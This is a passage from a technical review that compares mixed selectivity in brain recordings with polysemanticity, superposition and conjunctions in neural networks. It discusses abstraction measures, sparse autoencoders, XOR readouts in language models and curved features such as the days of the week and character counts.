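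The readout is correct if $k^2$ falls below the threshold and 1 falls above it, which happens exactly when $k$ is less than 1. At $k = 0.5$ the threshold is 0.625 and the two values are 0.25 and 1, so the readout generalises perfectly. At $k = 2$ the code is still three-dimensional, but the threshold is 2.5 and the values are 4 and 1, so the readout gives the wrong answer both times.

The reversal happens because "$a$ is true" and "exactly one is true" are equivalent while $b$ is 0, so nothing in the training data separates them. The readout relies more on the neuron whose activity changes more, which is neuron 1 when $k$ is below 1 and neuron 3 when $k$ is above 1. With a large $k$, the same readout therefore generalises perfectly as a detector of "exactly one is true". The code is still abstract, but for a variable an experimenter might not think to test.

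The angle between the coding directions also changes with $k$. Switching $a$ from 0 to 1 moves the activity by (1, 0, $k$) when $b$ is 0 and by (1, 0, $-k$) when $b$ is 1. The cosine of the angle between these vectors is $(1-k^2)/(1+k^2)$, which is positive only when $k$ is less than 1.

Noise sets a lower limit on useful values of $k$. Suppose each neuron's response varies independently from trial to trial with a standard deviation of 0.1, and the readouts are based on the average responses. The accuracies, rounded to whole percentages, are then:

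| $k$ | Detecting "exactly one is true" | Reading $a$ where $b$ is 1, after training where $b$ is 0 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 52% | 100% |
| 0.5 | 99% | 100% |
| 0.9 | 100% | 76% |
| 2 | 100% | 0% |

At $k = 0.5$, the population loses almost no shattering dimensionality or CCGP to the trade-off between them. In simulations, Bernardi and colleagues likewise found that a surprisingly wide range of distorted codes have both high shattering dimensionality and high CCGP for several variables.

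The result extends to any number of neurons. Let $u$ be the average change in activity when $a$ switches from 0 to 1, and let the actual change be $u+v$ when $b$ is 0 and $u-v$ when $b$ is 1. The vector $v$ is the combination term. A readout trained where $b$ is 0 points along $u+v$, and the two test conditions differ by $u-v$. Their separation along the readout is

$$(u+v)\cdot(u-v) = |u|^2 - |v|^2$$

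So the readout orders the test conditions correctly if the average effect of $a$ is larger than the combination term, and incorrectly if it is smaller. The threshold must also fall between the test conditions, and it may not if switching $b$ moves the activity a long way along the readout direction. The formula does not include the number of dimensions.

### Monkeys that inferred a hidden rule

Bernardi and colleagues tested real neurons with a task in which the rules changed without warning. Two monkeys held down a button and saw one of four familiar images. The correct response was to let go for two of the images and to keep holding for the other two. Correct responses earned a reward for only two of the images. After 50 to 70 trials, the correct response reversed for every image and the reward changed for two of them. The four images and two sets of rules, or contexts, make eight conditions.

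In the trials the researchers analysed, no visible cue indicated the context. After the context switched, the monkeys did worse than chance on the first image but better than chance on images they had not yet seen under the new rules. They had evidently grouped the rules instead of relearning each image separately.

The researchers recorded 1,378 neurons, with 629 in the hippocampus, a structure important for memory, and the rest in two prefrontal areas, 414 in the dorsolateral prefrontal cortex and 335 in the anterior cingulate cortex. They first examined activity just before the neurons could respond to a new image. Shattering dimensionality was between 0.70 and 0.75 in the three areas, and a readout could decode most of the 35 variables, but very few were abstract. Context and the reward value of the previous trial were abstract in all three areas. The previous action was abstract in the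 two prefrontal areas, but in the hippocampus it was decodable without being abstract.

A code with no combination terms would place the eight conditions at the corners of a box. To test whether such a code could explain the results, the researchers simulated one and adjusted it to match the measured CCGP. In each area, all 100 simulations had a lower shattering dimensionality than the real neurons. The brain's code therefore contained combination terms that raised its dimensionality, but it was still abstract, like the three-neuron code with $k$ between 0 and 1. The abstract variables also did not depend mainly on neurons with pure selectivity.

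Once an image appeared, shattering dimensionality rose to about 0.88 in all three areas. In the dorsolateral prefrontal cortex, a readout trained on all conditions could still identify the context about 90% of the time, but CCGP for context fell to chance. The monkey now had to combine context with the image to choose a response, so nonlinear mixing of the two is a plausible cause, but the monkey decided too quickly for the researchers to test this. The same neurons can apparently represent a variable abstractly and then stop doing so within a second.

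CCGP for context was also lower when the monkeys made mistakes, by 0.11 in the hippocampus and about 0.07 in each prefrontal area. Ordinary decoding of context fell by an estimated 0.05 to 0.07, nearly as much as CCGP did in the prefrontal areas, but these estimates were much less certain and the drops were not significant. The results are therefore only weak evidence that mistakes came with a loss of abstraction rather than of information.

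### Abstract codes in people

Courellis and colleagues (2024) used a similar task with 17 patients who had electrodes in their brains to monitor epileptic seizures. They recorded more than 3,000 neurons in six brain areas, according to the team's account, *The shape of our thoughts*. Patients learned whether to respond left or right to each image and whether a correct response earned 5 or 25 cents. Both depended on a hidden context that changed without a signal.

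When patients could infer the new rules after a switch, context and image identity had above-chance CCGP in the hippocampus. This abstract format appeared whether patients worked out the rules themselves or had them explained. The monkeys had trained extensively before recording began, so the human study adds evidence that such a format can appear quickly. The human study also complicates the analogy with late layers, because the researchers did not find the effect in the other five areas, including the medial frontal cortex.

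A recording from the human hippocampus also provides a real case of a reversed readout. In *Neural geometry in the human hippocampus enables generalization* (2026), people pursued prey on a screen. The researchers trained a readout to tell from neural activity whether the person's own position was on the left or right, then applied it to the prey's position. Its accuracy was 0.73 for prey the person chose to chase and 0.32 for prey the person ignored. The second figure is significantly worse than guessing, so the code for the ignored prey's position was related to the code for the person's own position, but with left and right swapped.

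### From a rich code to a simple one

The geometry of a code can also change from rich to simple during a single decision. In *Sequential neuronal processing of number values, abstract decision, and action*, Viswanathan, Stein and Nieder (2024) trained two monkeys to judge whether two displays contained the same number of dots. Each display showed one, three or nine dots for half a second and was followed by a one-second delay. A coloured square then indicated whether the monkey should report "same" by letting go of a bar or by holding on to it. Until the square appeared, the monkey could decide whether the numbers matched but could not plan a movement.

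The researchers recorded 691 neurons in the dorsolateral prefrontal cortex. While a display was visible, a readout could identify the number of dots, but the code depended on order, so a readout trained on the first number failed on the second, and vice versa. Towards the end of the second display, a readout could distinguish "same" from "different" with almost 100% accuracy. In the delay that followed, information about the individual numbers faded and the activity settled into a simpler code for the decision.

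To check whether this code was abstract, the researchers trained a readout on trials with two of the three numbers and tested it on trials with the third. It performed well above chance for each left-out number. The test was fairly easy, since every "different" trial paired the new number with a familiar one, and there were only three numbers.

A neuron that responds to "same" has nonlinear mixed selectivity for the two numbers, like the neuron that detects a match between fruit and smell. Yet the population computed this combination and then represented it as a single variable that one word can describe. Of the neurons selective for the decision, 58% were not significantly selective for anything else the researchers tested.

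Learning can move a code in the same direction over a longer period. In *Learning shapes neural geometry in the primate prefrontal cortex* (2026), monkeys learned a task in which colours indicated the context, with blue and green in one set of stimuli and pink and khaki in another. Early on, neurons that distinguished the contexts in one set tended not to do so in the other, with a correlation of −0.15. By the end of training, the correlation had risen to 0.37, and a readout of context trained on one set worked on the other. So a mixed code recorded at the start of learning may not show how the same neurons will represent the task later.

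Higher dimensionality sometimes comes with worse generalisation, as the trade-off predicts. *Cerebellar output shapes cortical preparatory activity during motor adaptation* (2025) reports that electrical stimulation raised the dimensionality of motor cortex activity as animals prepared to move, and lowered CCGP. Although this was an intervention, the stimulation could have changed both properties without one causing the other.

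### Few categories across the mouse cortex

The experiments above each sampled a few areas. The preprint *Rarely categorical, always high-dimensional* by Posani, Wang and colleagues (2024) covers more than 14,000 neurons in 43 regions of the mouse cortex. All the mice did the same task, turning a wheel to centre an image for a reward, so differences between regions could not come from differences between tasks.

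The Transmitter's *Most neurons in mouse cortex defy functional categories* describes the neurons within a region outside the primary sensory areas as an undefined blob. Groups emerged when the researchers compared neurons from different regions, so a neuron's responses carried information about its region even when its neighbours were very diverse. Stefano Fusi, a senior author of the study, advised other researchers: "Don't reduce everything to the label you attach to neurons."

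This is good advice about neurons, but it doesn't rule out labels for directions. According to *Upending Decades of Debate, Scientists Discover Most Neurons are Jacks-of-All-Trades* (Columbia's Zuckerman Institute, 2026), the findings imply that researchers can decode variables from populations of neurons even when they struggle to do so from individual neurons. When the study was published in *Nature* in 2026, its title had "highly separable" in place of "always high-dimensional". The new wording fits shattering dimensionality better because shattering dimensionality is a measure of accuracy.

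Dimensionality can fall between sensory areas and more abstract ones. *Structured interconnectivity optimizes neural geometry for balancing specificity and generalization* (2025) compared two successive stages of the monkey's object-recognition pathway, using recordings from 307 neurons. The effective dimensionality of the patterns for object categories fell from 32.4 at the earlier stage to 24.2 at the later one, where the patterns for each category were also more tightly clustered.

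### Networks that answer many questions

Artificial networks can develop the same combination of properties. Bernardi and colleagues trained a small network to report whether images of handwritten digits from 1 to 8 showed an odd or even number, and whether that number was greater than 4. In the last layer before the output, only these two of the 35 possible variables had a CCGP significantly above chance. Yet a linear readout could decode all 35, with an average accuracy of 0.96. So a late layer can make nearly every grouping of its inputs decodable and still be abstract in the variables its task requires.

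Johnston and Fusi (2023), in *Abstract representations emerge naturally in neural networks trained to perform multiple tasks*, asked what kind of training produces abstract codes. They began with five independent quantities, which could stand for properties such as the colour and shape of a berry. A first network scrambled these into a code with an effective dimensionality of about 190 and about 4% of its units active at a time. A readout trained on half the range of the original quantities did much worse on the other half.

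A second network received this scrambled code and learned to answer one or more yes-or-no questions. A randomly placed flat boundary in the five-dimensional space of quantities separated the yes answers from the no answers for each question, so the answer usually depended on several quantities. With one question, the code in the layer before the output collapsed to a single dimension, and with two it began to form a plane. Once there were at least as many questions as quantities, the network recovered an abstract code for all five, even though no question was about any of them alone.

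The code was probably abstract because all the answers depended on weighted sums of the same five quantities, so a layer that represented those quantities as directions could be used for every question. Language models also learn many tasks at once and may face a similar pressure. But the flat boundaries favour abstraction. If the answers depend on combinations that no weighted sum can capture, the network has to represent those combinations too, and Johnston and Fusi report that abstraction depends on how curved the boundaries are.

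### How strong the combination terms are

Step 2 of the four-step argument is that no short sum of features that each have one meaning can reproduce a high-dimensional mixed code. The three-neuron code is a small counterexample. It mixes variables nonlinearly and uses every dimension that four conditions allow, but it is exactly the sum of the three features "$a$ is true", "$b$ is true" and "exactly one is true".

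Even an incomplete description can explain much of the population's activity if the combination terms are weak. If the four conditions are equally common, the first two features account for 89% of the variance in that activity when $k$ is 0.5, but only 33% when $k$ is 2. A high-dimensional code can therefore still be legible if its combination terms are weak or if the strong ones have short descriptions of their own.

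With more variables, weak terms can add up. Ten binary variables have ten single-variable terms and 1,013 possible combination terms. If 400 of the combination terms lie at right angles to one another and each is a twentieth as long as the average effect of $a$, their sum is as long as that effect. A readout of $a$ could then fail in a new situation even though no single combination term was large enough to notice. Describing 400 terms one by one would also violate the requirement that a description be short enough to read. The sceptic's case is therefore much stronger for a code with many small combination terms than for one with a few large ones.

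Researchers also need to know which variables to test. Bernardi and colleagues could check all 35 even divisions of their eight conditions, but the 24 conditions of the object-memory task have 1,352,078 such divisions, and ordinary text doesn't come with a list of conditions. A language model could represent a variable abstractly without anyone thinking to look for it, so researchers use methods such as sparse autoencoders, which search for directions without needing a list of variables.

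## Combinations and superposition as two reasons a unit responds to many things

Sparse autoencoders assume that each activation is a sum of a few directions. This assumption fits a late layer whose units respond to many things because of superposition. If the units instead respond to combinations, as many prefrontal neurons do, the sum is inaccurate wherever two features interact, and the dictionary may need an extra entry for each interacting pair.

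### Four causes of a polysemantic unit

The mildest cause of a unit responding to many things is rotation, where the features lie at right angles to one another but don't line up with the units. A researcher should then be able to rotate the axes and recover every feature without interference, and should find no more features than the layer has dimensions.

Another cause is superposition. Counting more recovered features than dimensions would be good evidence for it, but such a count is hard to get. Shi and colleagues describe a study in which Gurnee and colleagues found single neurons in early layers of the Pythia language models that responded to both a compound word and unrelated phrases. The sum of three such neurons picked out one compound word almost perfectly. Gurnee and colleagues took this as a sign of superposition but did not try to show that features outnumbered neurons.

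Features can also share a neuron without a shortage of space. *Spectral Superposition* (2026) summarises work by Lecomte and colleagues in which random starting weights put several features on one neuron. Training then reinforced the overlap, even though the network had room to keep the features apart. *Towards Combinatorial Interpretability of Neural Computation* (2025) also reports polysemantic coding with fewer features than neurons.

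A unit may also respond to a conjunction. If a language model has a unit for the basketball player Michael Jordan, the unit will respond to "Michael" followed by "Jordan" but not to either name in other company. To test for a conjunction, a researcher can compare the whole layer's activation in four conditions, where the subscripts show whether $a$ and $b$ are true:

$$\Delta = x_{11} - x_{10} - x_{01} + x_{00}$$

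$\Delta$ is the interaction term from the analysis of variance, computed for every unit at once. If the features add, $\Delta$ is zero, even if the network has rotated or superposed them. In the three-neuron code, $\Delta$ is $(0, 0, -2k)$.

The fourth cause is composition without separate features, where no part of the pattern stands for a part of the input. Suppose a network numbers a thousand animals and writes each number in binary on ten units. Each unit responds to about half of the animals, which may have nothing in common, and rotating the axes doesn't reveal separate features. A network that memorises a lot of arbitrary data might use a similar code. Researchers can recognise this case because studying 900 of the animals doesn't help them predict the pattern for the next one, and the dictionary keeps growing with the number of animals.

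Superposition can look like a conjunction after a nonlinear function is applied. For example, when the three features that lie 120 degrees apart in two dimensions are passed through a ReLU, feature 1 alone gives (1, 0), feature 2 alone gives (0, 0.87), and the two together give (0.5, 0.87). The first neuron's interaction $\Delta$ is 0.5 − 0 − 1 + 0 = −0.5, so an analysis of variance would class the neuron as nonlinear mixed, although nobody built the network to detect the pair. This mistake is more likely in an experiment that presents all combinations equally often, because superposition relies on features that are rarely active together. To show that the network uses a conjunction, a researcher must therefore not only find a nonzero $\Delta$ but also remove the interaction and check that the network's behaviour changes when both features are present.

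Some units may only seem polysemantic. *Polysemanticity or Polysemy?* (2026) points out that inputs that appear to involve several concepts may share a single word form, such as "bank" in texts about money and texts about rivers. It is also easy to see a single concept in a unit that doesn't represent one. Shi and colleagues cite a finding that the inputs that most strongly activate a random direction look coherent about as often as those for a trained neuron. They add that nobody has measured how much each cause contributes to polysemanticity in a trained model.

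### What the shared name hides

Researchers equate mixed selectivity in neuroscience with polysemanticity in interpretability, and the comparison is fair as a description of what single units do. Both fields started by recording one unit at a time, found units that no single label fits, and turned to studying populations instead.

However, the theories behind the two terms assume different inputs. In the monkeys' object-memory task, every variable had a value on every trial, whereas the theory of superposition assumes that nearly all features are absent at any given moment.

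The theories also differ on what can be recovered from the units' responses. Superposition is useful to a network only if later layers can still recover each feature separately. Shi and colleagues contrast this with an analysis of mixed selectivity by Orhan and Ma, who found that mixing can make it harder to recover the separate stimuli. In Orhan and Ma's simulations, mixing impaired recovery more than halving the strength of the neurons' responses did. They suggest that mixing may suit tasks that depend on a function of the stimuli rather than on each stimulus alone.

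Polysemantic neurons in a late layer are therefore not evidence for step 3 of the four-step argument, the claim that late layers use codes like those in the prefrontal cortex. The neurons could result from rotation or superposition, and the argument gives no reason to think that either would prevent a search for directions from succeeding. Combinations and superposition also predict different effects of widening a layer, because extra width should reduce superposition but will not remove a network's need for a conjunction.

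### What a sparse dictionary does with a conjunction

Suppose an SAE for the three-neuron code has trained only on inputs where at most one of $a$ and $b$ is true. It has an entry along $(1, 0, k)$ for $a$ and another along $(0, 1, k)$ for $b$. When both are true, the two entries add up to $(1, 1, 2k)$, but the actual pattern is $(1, 1, 0)$, so the error has length $2k$. With $k = 0.5$, cutting both strengths to two thirds reduces the error only from 1 to 0.82, and the description then understates how much of $a$ and $b$ is present.

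A third entry can remove the error in two natural ways. The dictionary can have one entry per neuron, which gives the features "$a$ is true", "$b$ is true" and "exactly one is true", or one entry per condition, which gives "only $a$", "only $b$" and "both". Both dictionaries reconstruct every pattern perfectly, so the choice between them depends on the sparsity penalty. The table shows the sum of the strengths when every entry has length one.

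| Condition | One entry per neuron | One entry per condition |
|---|---|---|
| Only $a$ | $1 + k$ | $\sqrt{1 + k^2}$ |
| Only $b$ | $1 + k$ | $\sqrt{1 + k^2}$ |
| Both | 2 | 1.41 |

For any $k$ above zero, the second dictionary has a lower loss in every condition. An SAE with enough entries will therefore tend to learn entries for "only $a$", "only $b$" and "both", with no single entry for $a$. Each entry has a short description, but you have to check two of them to know whether $a$ is true.

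Even when $k$ is zero and the network only adds the two features, an entry for "both" lowers the penalty on the pair from 2 to 1.41. An SAE can therefore contain a conjunction that the network does not compute. Whether the entry is worth including depends on how often the pair occurs. *The Rate-Distortion-Polysemanticity Tradeoff in SAEs* (2026) concludes more generally that SAE entries mix features that often occur together, whether or not the features are correlated. For example, two independent features that are each present 90% of the time are uncorrelated but occur together 81% of the time.

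An entry labelled "$a$ and $b$" is therefore weak evidence of a conjunction in the network, and $\Delta$ is a better test because it doesn't depend on the dictionary. Some evidence also suggests that interactions make up a small part of what SAEs miss. *Feature Integration Spaces* (Claflin, 2026) used an SAE's features to predict the SAE's errors in the middle layer of a language model, and products of features accounted for only 4.5% of the improvement.

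### How many conjunctions a network needs

The number of possible conjunctions grows much faster than the number of variables. Twenty binary variables have 190 pairs, 1,140 triples and 1,048,576 joint states. Even with one entry per pair, a dictionary with 16 million entries, the size of the one for GPT-4, could cover only about 5,700 features. *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (2026) describes a general ordering in which active features are far fewer than neurons, neurons are far fewer than features, and features are far fewer than the patterns in which they can be active.

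But a dictionary only needs to hold the conjunctions that occur and that the network uses. If at most three of the twenty variables are ever true at once, there are 1,351 possible joint states instead of about a million. Many of those may not need their own entry. For a French text about cooking, one feature can raise the scores of French words and another the scores of cooking words, and together they favour French cooking words. Adding separate effects this way doesn't work for "Michael Jordan", because neither name alone implies basketball.

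Computing conjunctions also takes up a network's weights. Shi and colleagues report a counting argument by Adler and Shavit that a design needs at least on the order of $N \log N$ bits of weights if it can output a chosen set of $N$ conjunctions in any order just by changing the weights. A trained network can't have a purpose-built circuit for every combination, so it must be selective. This helps the optimist somewhat, but a list of several million conjunctions would still be far too long for anyone to read in full.

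### "Exactly one of two" in a language model

An early experiment suggested that language models are less selective than this. In *What's up with LLMs representing XORs of arbitrary features*, Sam Marks (2024) set out to refute a remark by a colleague, Rohin Shah, and ended up agreeing with it. The experiment used 1,500 statements about the locations of cities and their 1,500 negations, such as "The city of Chicago is not in Madagascar". Half of the statements and their negations began with "Alice:" and the rest with "Bob:". XOR means "exactly one of the two is true", and it is one of the two sortings that a linear readout cannot make from $a$ and $b$ alone.

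Marks trained linear readouts on the residual stream at layer 14 of 40 in LLaMA-2-13B, a language model from Meta. The readouts could detect whether a text either began with "Alice" or contained "not", but not both, although the model had no obvious reason to compute this. Marks also tried several other pairs of features, including whether a text contained "true" and whether it contained "banana", and every readout had perfect or nearly perfect accuracy.

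In the discussion under the post, however, another researcher reported running a similar test on a different model and getting over 90% accuracy for the separate features but at most 75% for XOR. If the four combinations of true and false are equally common, a readout that detects "at least one is true" scores 75%, because it is wrong only when both are true. So 75% is not evidence that a model represents XOR.

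Marks considered whether the combination could be readable by chance because activations have so many dimensions, but rejected that explanation after repeating the test on a copy of the model with shuffled weights. A commenter objected that a shuffled network isn't a fair comparison because it has no useful general representations. Shi and colleagues cite a proof by Hänni and colleagues that also supports the chance explanation. It shows that suitable random one-layer networks make every "both are true" combination of sparse inputs readable, with an error that shrinks as the layer gets wider.

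Marks found it most plausible that the model computes many useful features, some of which happen to correlate with "both are true", and that a readout can add up their weak signals. One commenter proposed interference instead: the model computes $a$ slightly differently when $b$ is present, because the two computations share components. Another suggested that the model computes many combinations early on in case later layers need them. Under the first two explanations, the combination would be a by-product with little or no role in the model's behaviour. Marks did not remove the combination to see what would change, so the experiment can't show whether the model uses it.

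The combination was also much weaker than its parts. Marks ranked the directions in which activations varied most. "Contains not" lay along the first and "begins with Alice" along the third, while their XOR appeared only from the sixth onwards. A readout of whether a statement was true, trained on the "Alice" statements, also worked on the "Bob" statements. The three-neuron code behaves this way when $k$ is below 1. A readout trained on plain statements and tested on negated ones did worse.

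Marks worried that if a model represents the XOR of every pair of features, it might also represent XORs of XORs, and so on, until $N$ features become about $2^N$. A commenter showed that this is impossible, because the activations would need at least $2^{N/2}$ dimensions for linear readouts to tell, for every subset of the $N$ features, whether an odd number of them are true. The residual stream in LLaMA-2-13B has 5,120 dimensions, which is too few for even 25 features. Any real model must therefore leave out most of the higher combinations.

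### How combinations become readable without a unit for each

Newgas (2025), in *Compressed Computation*, built a toy network that shows how readable combinations can arise. Three of its 100 inputs were active at a time, and it had to output, for each of the 4,950 pairs of inputs, whether both were active. Its hidden layer usually had 1,000 neurons, too few to have one for each pair.

Training settled on a simple solution. Each neuron gave every input one of two weights, typically about 0.1 or −0.25, seemingly at random. For any given pair, the neurons therefore fall into four groups. Group A has the positive weight for both inputs, group B1 only for the first, group B2 only for the second, and group C for neither. With a constant of 0.05, a ReLU and no other active inputs, the responses are:

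| Active inputs | A | B1 | B2 | C | 4(A + C − B1 − B2) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0 |
| First only | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Second only | 0.15 | 0 | 0.15 | 0 | 0 |
| Both | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

A weighted sum of the four groups detects the pair, although no single neuron does. Other active inputs add noise, which the readout reduces by averaging over the neurons in each group. Every neuron contributes to every pair, so every neuron looks polysemantic. The network used the same solution even when it had 4,950 neurons, enough for one per pair. One likely reason is that training penalised large weights, which favours spreading each computation across many neurons.

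Different weights on the same four groups give XOR, so a layer that makes one combination readable makes the others readable too. However, the weights for XOR are about 2.4 times as large overall as those for a single input, so Newgas argues that training will usually favour the simpler readout. This would explain why readouts of single features worked in new situations even though Marks could find XORs. Newgas also froze the first layer at random weights and found a similar pattern in the readout. Being able to read a combination from a layer is therefore weak evidence that training put it there.

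Networks do not always share neurons in this way. Shi and colleagues describe experiments in which 50 neurons had to apply a ReLU to 100 sparse features. When trained with the usual squared error, the network handled half the features and dropped the rest. It spread all 100 across its neurons only when the loss penalized large errors more heavily.

In a later test on language models, *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* (Lee and Kondor, 2026) found a less dramatic result than Marks's. In two small Pythia models, a linear readout was enough for "both are true", but XOR required a quadratic readout, which can multiply two scores together. Lee and Kondor measured this from the scores of readouts for the separate features, so the result largely follows from the fact that no weighted sum of $a$ and $b$ gives their XOR. It doesn't rule out a faint XOR direction elsewhere in the activation. Their task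 about agreement between different tokens is more informative. There, adding one product of two linear scores beat a linear readout by 17 to 20 percentage points on a standard measure of accuracy, so a linear readout evidently misses much of the information about the combination in that task.

### When units specialise

Sometimes a unit does represent a single variable. In *Range, not Independence, Drives Modularity in Biologically Inspired Representations*, Dorrell, Hsu and colleagues (2024) worked out when this should happen in networks that cannot have negative activity and that use as little energy as possible. They found that it depends less on whether the variables are correlated than on whether their extreme values can occur together.

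Suppose two uncorrelated variables each range from −1 to 1 and average zero. A neuron for one variable must add a constant of 1 to keep its activity from going negative. Energy use grows with the square of the constant, so two specialised neurons use 1 + 1 = 2 units. A mixed neuron that adds the two variables needs a constant of 2 if both can be −1 at once. It then uses 4 units, so specialising uses less energy. If the variables are never both −1 and their lowest possible sum is −1.2, the mixed neuron needs a constant of 1.2 and uses 1.44 units, so mixing uses less energy.

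For a simple linear network, Dorrell and colleagues proved an exact version of this condition, and they built a case in which removing one data point turned specialised neurons into mixed ones. Nonlinear networks followed the same trend. Removing corners from the variables' joint range, where extreme values occur together, caused much more mixing than adding correlations that left the corners in place.

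The theory may also explain a conflict between two experiments on grid cells, neurons that fire at regularly spaced positions as an animal moves. In one, rewards distorted the grid, so the neurons mixed position with reward. In the other, the grid rotated but still encoded only position. Rewards in the first experiment stayed in fixed places during a day, so many combinations of position and reward never occurred. In the second, the animals also searched for randomly placed rewards, which made every combination possible. When Dorrell and colleagues trained networks on similar environments, neurons mixed position with reward only when every environment had fixed rewards.

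If something similar holds in language models, they should have many mixed neurons, because many combinations of features never occur in text. But the mixing that the theory derives exactly is linear. It resembles rotation more than conjunction, so each variable keeps its own direction even when no neuron is devoted to it. The theory also assumes that the network reconstructs its variables perfectly. If the network can use less energy by giving up some accuracy, it may ignore very rare combinations.

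Dorrell and colleagues also show how an experimenter can find mixing that isn't there. They trained a network to track three objects whose positions were correlated, and each neuron specialised in one object. An analysis that included only two of the objects made the neurons for the third look mixed. They suspect that leaving out variables in this way has inflated some reports of mixed selectivity in the brain, though they think many of the reported neurons really are mixed. A researcher who tests a language model with a short list of concepts runs the same risk.

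### Extracting features from brains and networks

If rotation or superposition also explains much of the apparent mixing in brains, methods that search for directions should work on neural recordings. Klindt, Sanborn and colleagues tried such methods on an image-recognition network and three sets of recordings from visual areas of the brain. They scored each direction by the similarity of the five images that activated it most. In the network, the directions found by a clustering method scored higher than single neurons, and the same was largely true in the brain data.

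They interpreted this as evidence for superposition, but their main analysis used 256 directions in a layer of 256 neurons, so a rotation of the neuron axes could produce the same result without superposition. They chose an early layer because their automatic score matched human judgements best there. The advantage of directions over single neurons was largest for colour and shrank for more abstract kinds of similarity, so it is unclear how well the method would work in late layers.

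Klindt, O'Neill and colleagues (2025), in *From superposition to sparse codes*, tested more directly whether features add together. They gave an image-recognition transformer a picture of an elephant, a picture of a pink ball and a picture of both. The sum of the activations for the two separate pictures was similar to the activation for the combined picture. The same was true of photographs of a dog and a cat. Across ten further examples, the sum was significantly more similar to the combined activation than the two separate activations were to each other. This suggests that the model doesn't need a conjunction to represent objects that merely appear side by side.

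However, the test is lenient because it measures only the angle between the sum and the true activation. In the three-neuron code with $k = 0.2$, the sum and the true pattern have a cosine similarity of 0.96, but the length of the error is still 28% of the pattern's length. Klindt, O'Neill and colleagues' theory of why features should add also has a gap. Shi and colleagues note that its central theorem assumes there are as many dimensions as features, which excludes superposition.

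Sparse codes can make data easier to interpret without losing information about the brain. Klindt, O'Neill and colleagues describe a 2012 study in which Murphy and colleagues compared a sparse code for word meanings with a dense one. The two codes predicted brain scans about equally well, but the sparse code scored 92% on a test of whether people could make sense of the individual dimensions, while the dense code scored 46%.

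Longon, Klindt and Khosla (2025), in *Superposition disentanglement of neural representations reveals hidden alignment*, asked whether superposition makes two systems look less alike than they are. If each unit in one system carries a single feature and each unit in the other mixes $n$ features equally, the best match between two units has a correlation of only $1/\sqrt{n}$, or 0.58 for three features. The researchers trained pairs of toy networks on the same 64 features, and the two networks in each pair arranged their shared features differently. Comparing SAE entries instead of neurons gave a much better match for networks with 16 or 32 neurons, but a worse match for networks with eight, possibly because the two networks had kept different features.

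The match also improved between image-recognition networks trained from different starting weights, and between such networks and brain scans of people looking at photographs. For the brain comparison, the researchers predicted the scans from SAE entries but did not split the brain activity itself into features. The improvement suggests that the entries capture something networks and brains share. It can't show whether the brain's own neurons mix features through superposition or conjunction, because each point in a scan averages over many neurons.

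## Features that are curved or that interact

An SAE's sum of single directions misrepresents conjunctions and features that need several directions at once, such as the day of the week, which lies on a circle in some language models. People may still understand such a feature, since a circle may be easier to describe than the pieces an SAE splits it into.

### Days of the week

Any plane can be split into two directions, so researchers need a way to tell when the split is meaningful. In *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024) call a feature reducible if some rotation and shift splits it into parts that are statistically independent, or into parts that are never active together. Latitude and longitude might be an example of independent parts. A circle is not reducible in either way. Its coordinates are not independent, because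 when the first is at its maximum, the second must be zero. Both are also active at most points on the circle.

Engels and colleagues searched for such features by grouping SAE entries that point in similar directions and rebuilding the activations from one group at a time. In GPT-2, an early language model from OpenAI, the days of the week, the months and the years of the 20th century each formed a circle in calendar order. The researchers then gave two larger models 49 problems such as "Two days from Monday is". Mistral 7B solved 31 and Llama 3 8B solved 29. In early layers, moving the activation to another day's place on the circle and setting everything else to its average had almost as large an effect as replacing the whole activation with one from a prompt about that day. GPT-2 solved only eight of the 49 problems, so having the circle is not enough for a model to do the arithmetic.

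The sparsity penalty explains why an SAE breaks a circle up. Suppose $n$ entries of length one point in evenly spaced directions around a circle of radius one. A point that lies on an entry costs 1. A point midway between two entries needs both, and their strengths add up to

$$\frac{1}{\cos(180^\circ/n)}$$

This is 2 for three entries, 1.11 for seven and 1.01 for twenty. Adding entries always lowers the penalty, but the gain soon becomes small. For the days of the week, seven entries reach the minimum penalty of 1, and each has an obvious label. The labels leave out only the order of the days, which is in the angles between the entries.

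*Spokes, not a Ring* (Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim, 2026) suggests that seven labels, one for each day, may describe most of what the model uses in the circle. To test whether the model also uses the points between days, Gupta et al. moved activations around the circle at layer 2 of Llama-3.1-8B, which has 32 layers. The output hardly changed near each day and changed quickly in between. An earlier study had found smooth changes, but it moved activations at layer 28, where little computation remains before the output.

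The gaps between days did not encode the time of day either. Engels and colleagues had found that "very early on Monday" shifts the activation towards Sunday. Gupta and colleagues saw such shifts too, but the largest was 6.3 degrees, while neighbouring days were 44 to 60 degrees apart, and irrelevant phrases such as "very rainy" caused shifts of similar size. Moving the activation halfway to the next day changed the model's predicted hour by less than 0.02 hours, while an equally large push along a separate "late–early" direction changed it by one to two hours. When a prompt left it uncertain which of two days was meant, the activation usually stayed near one day's direction and moved inwards, as if that feature were weaker.

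The best-known curved feature, which represents the days of the week, therefore behaves largely like seven ordinary features. Gupta and colleagues caution that days are discrete to begin with, and that a continuous quantity such as colour might take values all along its curve.

### Counting the characters in a line

Claude 3.5 Haiku, a language model from Anthropic, provides better evidence for curved features. Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2025) studied how it determines where to break lines in fixed-width text in *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*. In one of their prompts, the lines hold 50 characters and the current line has used 42. The next word needs ten, including its space and full stop, so the model should start a new line. Its input consists of tokens, which don't include character counts, so the model has to compute the number of characters used, the line width and the length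 of the word it is about to write.

The researchers averaged the activations at layer 2 for each count from 1 to 150. Six dimensions captured 95% of the variance among these averages, which formed a twisting curve in those dimensions. Removing the six dimensions at an early layer greatly hurt the model's predictions only where the next token was a line break. Replacing the average for the true count with the average for another count changed where the model broke the line.

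Attention heads, the parts of a transformer that move information between positions, show why a curve is useful. A head compares a vector from the current token with a vector from each earlier token, and the dot product of the two determines how much it takes from there. Here the current token carries the count so far, and the previous line break carries the line width on a similar curve. In a simplified version with a plain circle, count $i$ sits at angle $i\delta$ and width $w$ at angle $w\delta$. If the head's weights rotate the count forward by $m\delta$, the dot product is

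$$\cos\big((i + m - w)\,\delta\big)$$

The head's response peaks when $m$ characters remain in the line, so that $w - i = m$, where $i$ is the current character position and $w$ is the line width. With $m = 5$, the head responds most at character 45 of a 50-character line and at character 75 of an 80-character line. If the model stored position and width as single numbers, the comparison would multiply $i$ by $w$, and the product would keep rising with no peak near the end of the line.

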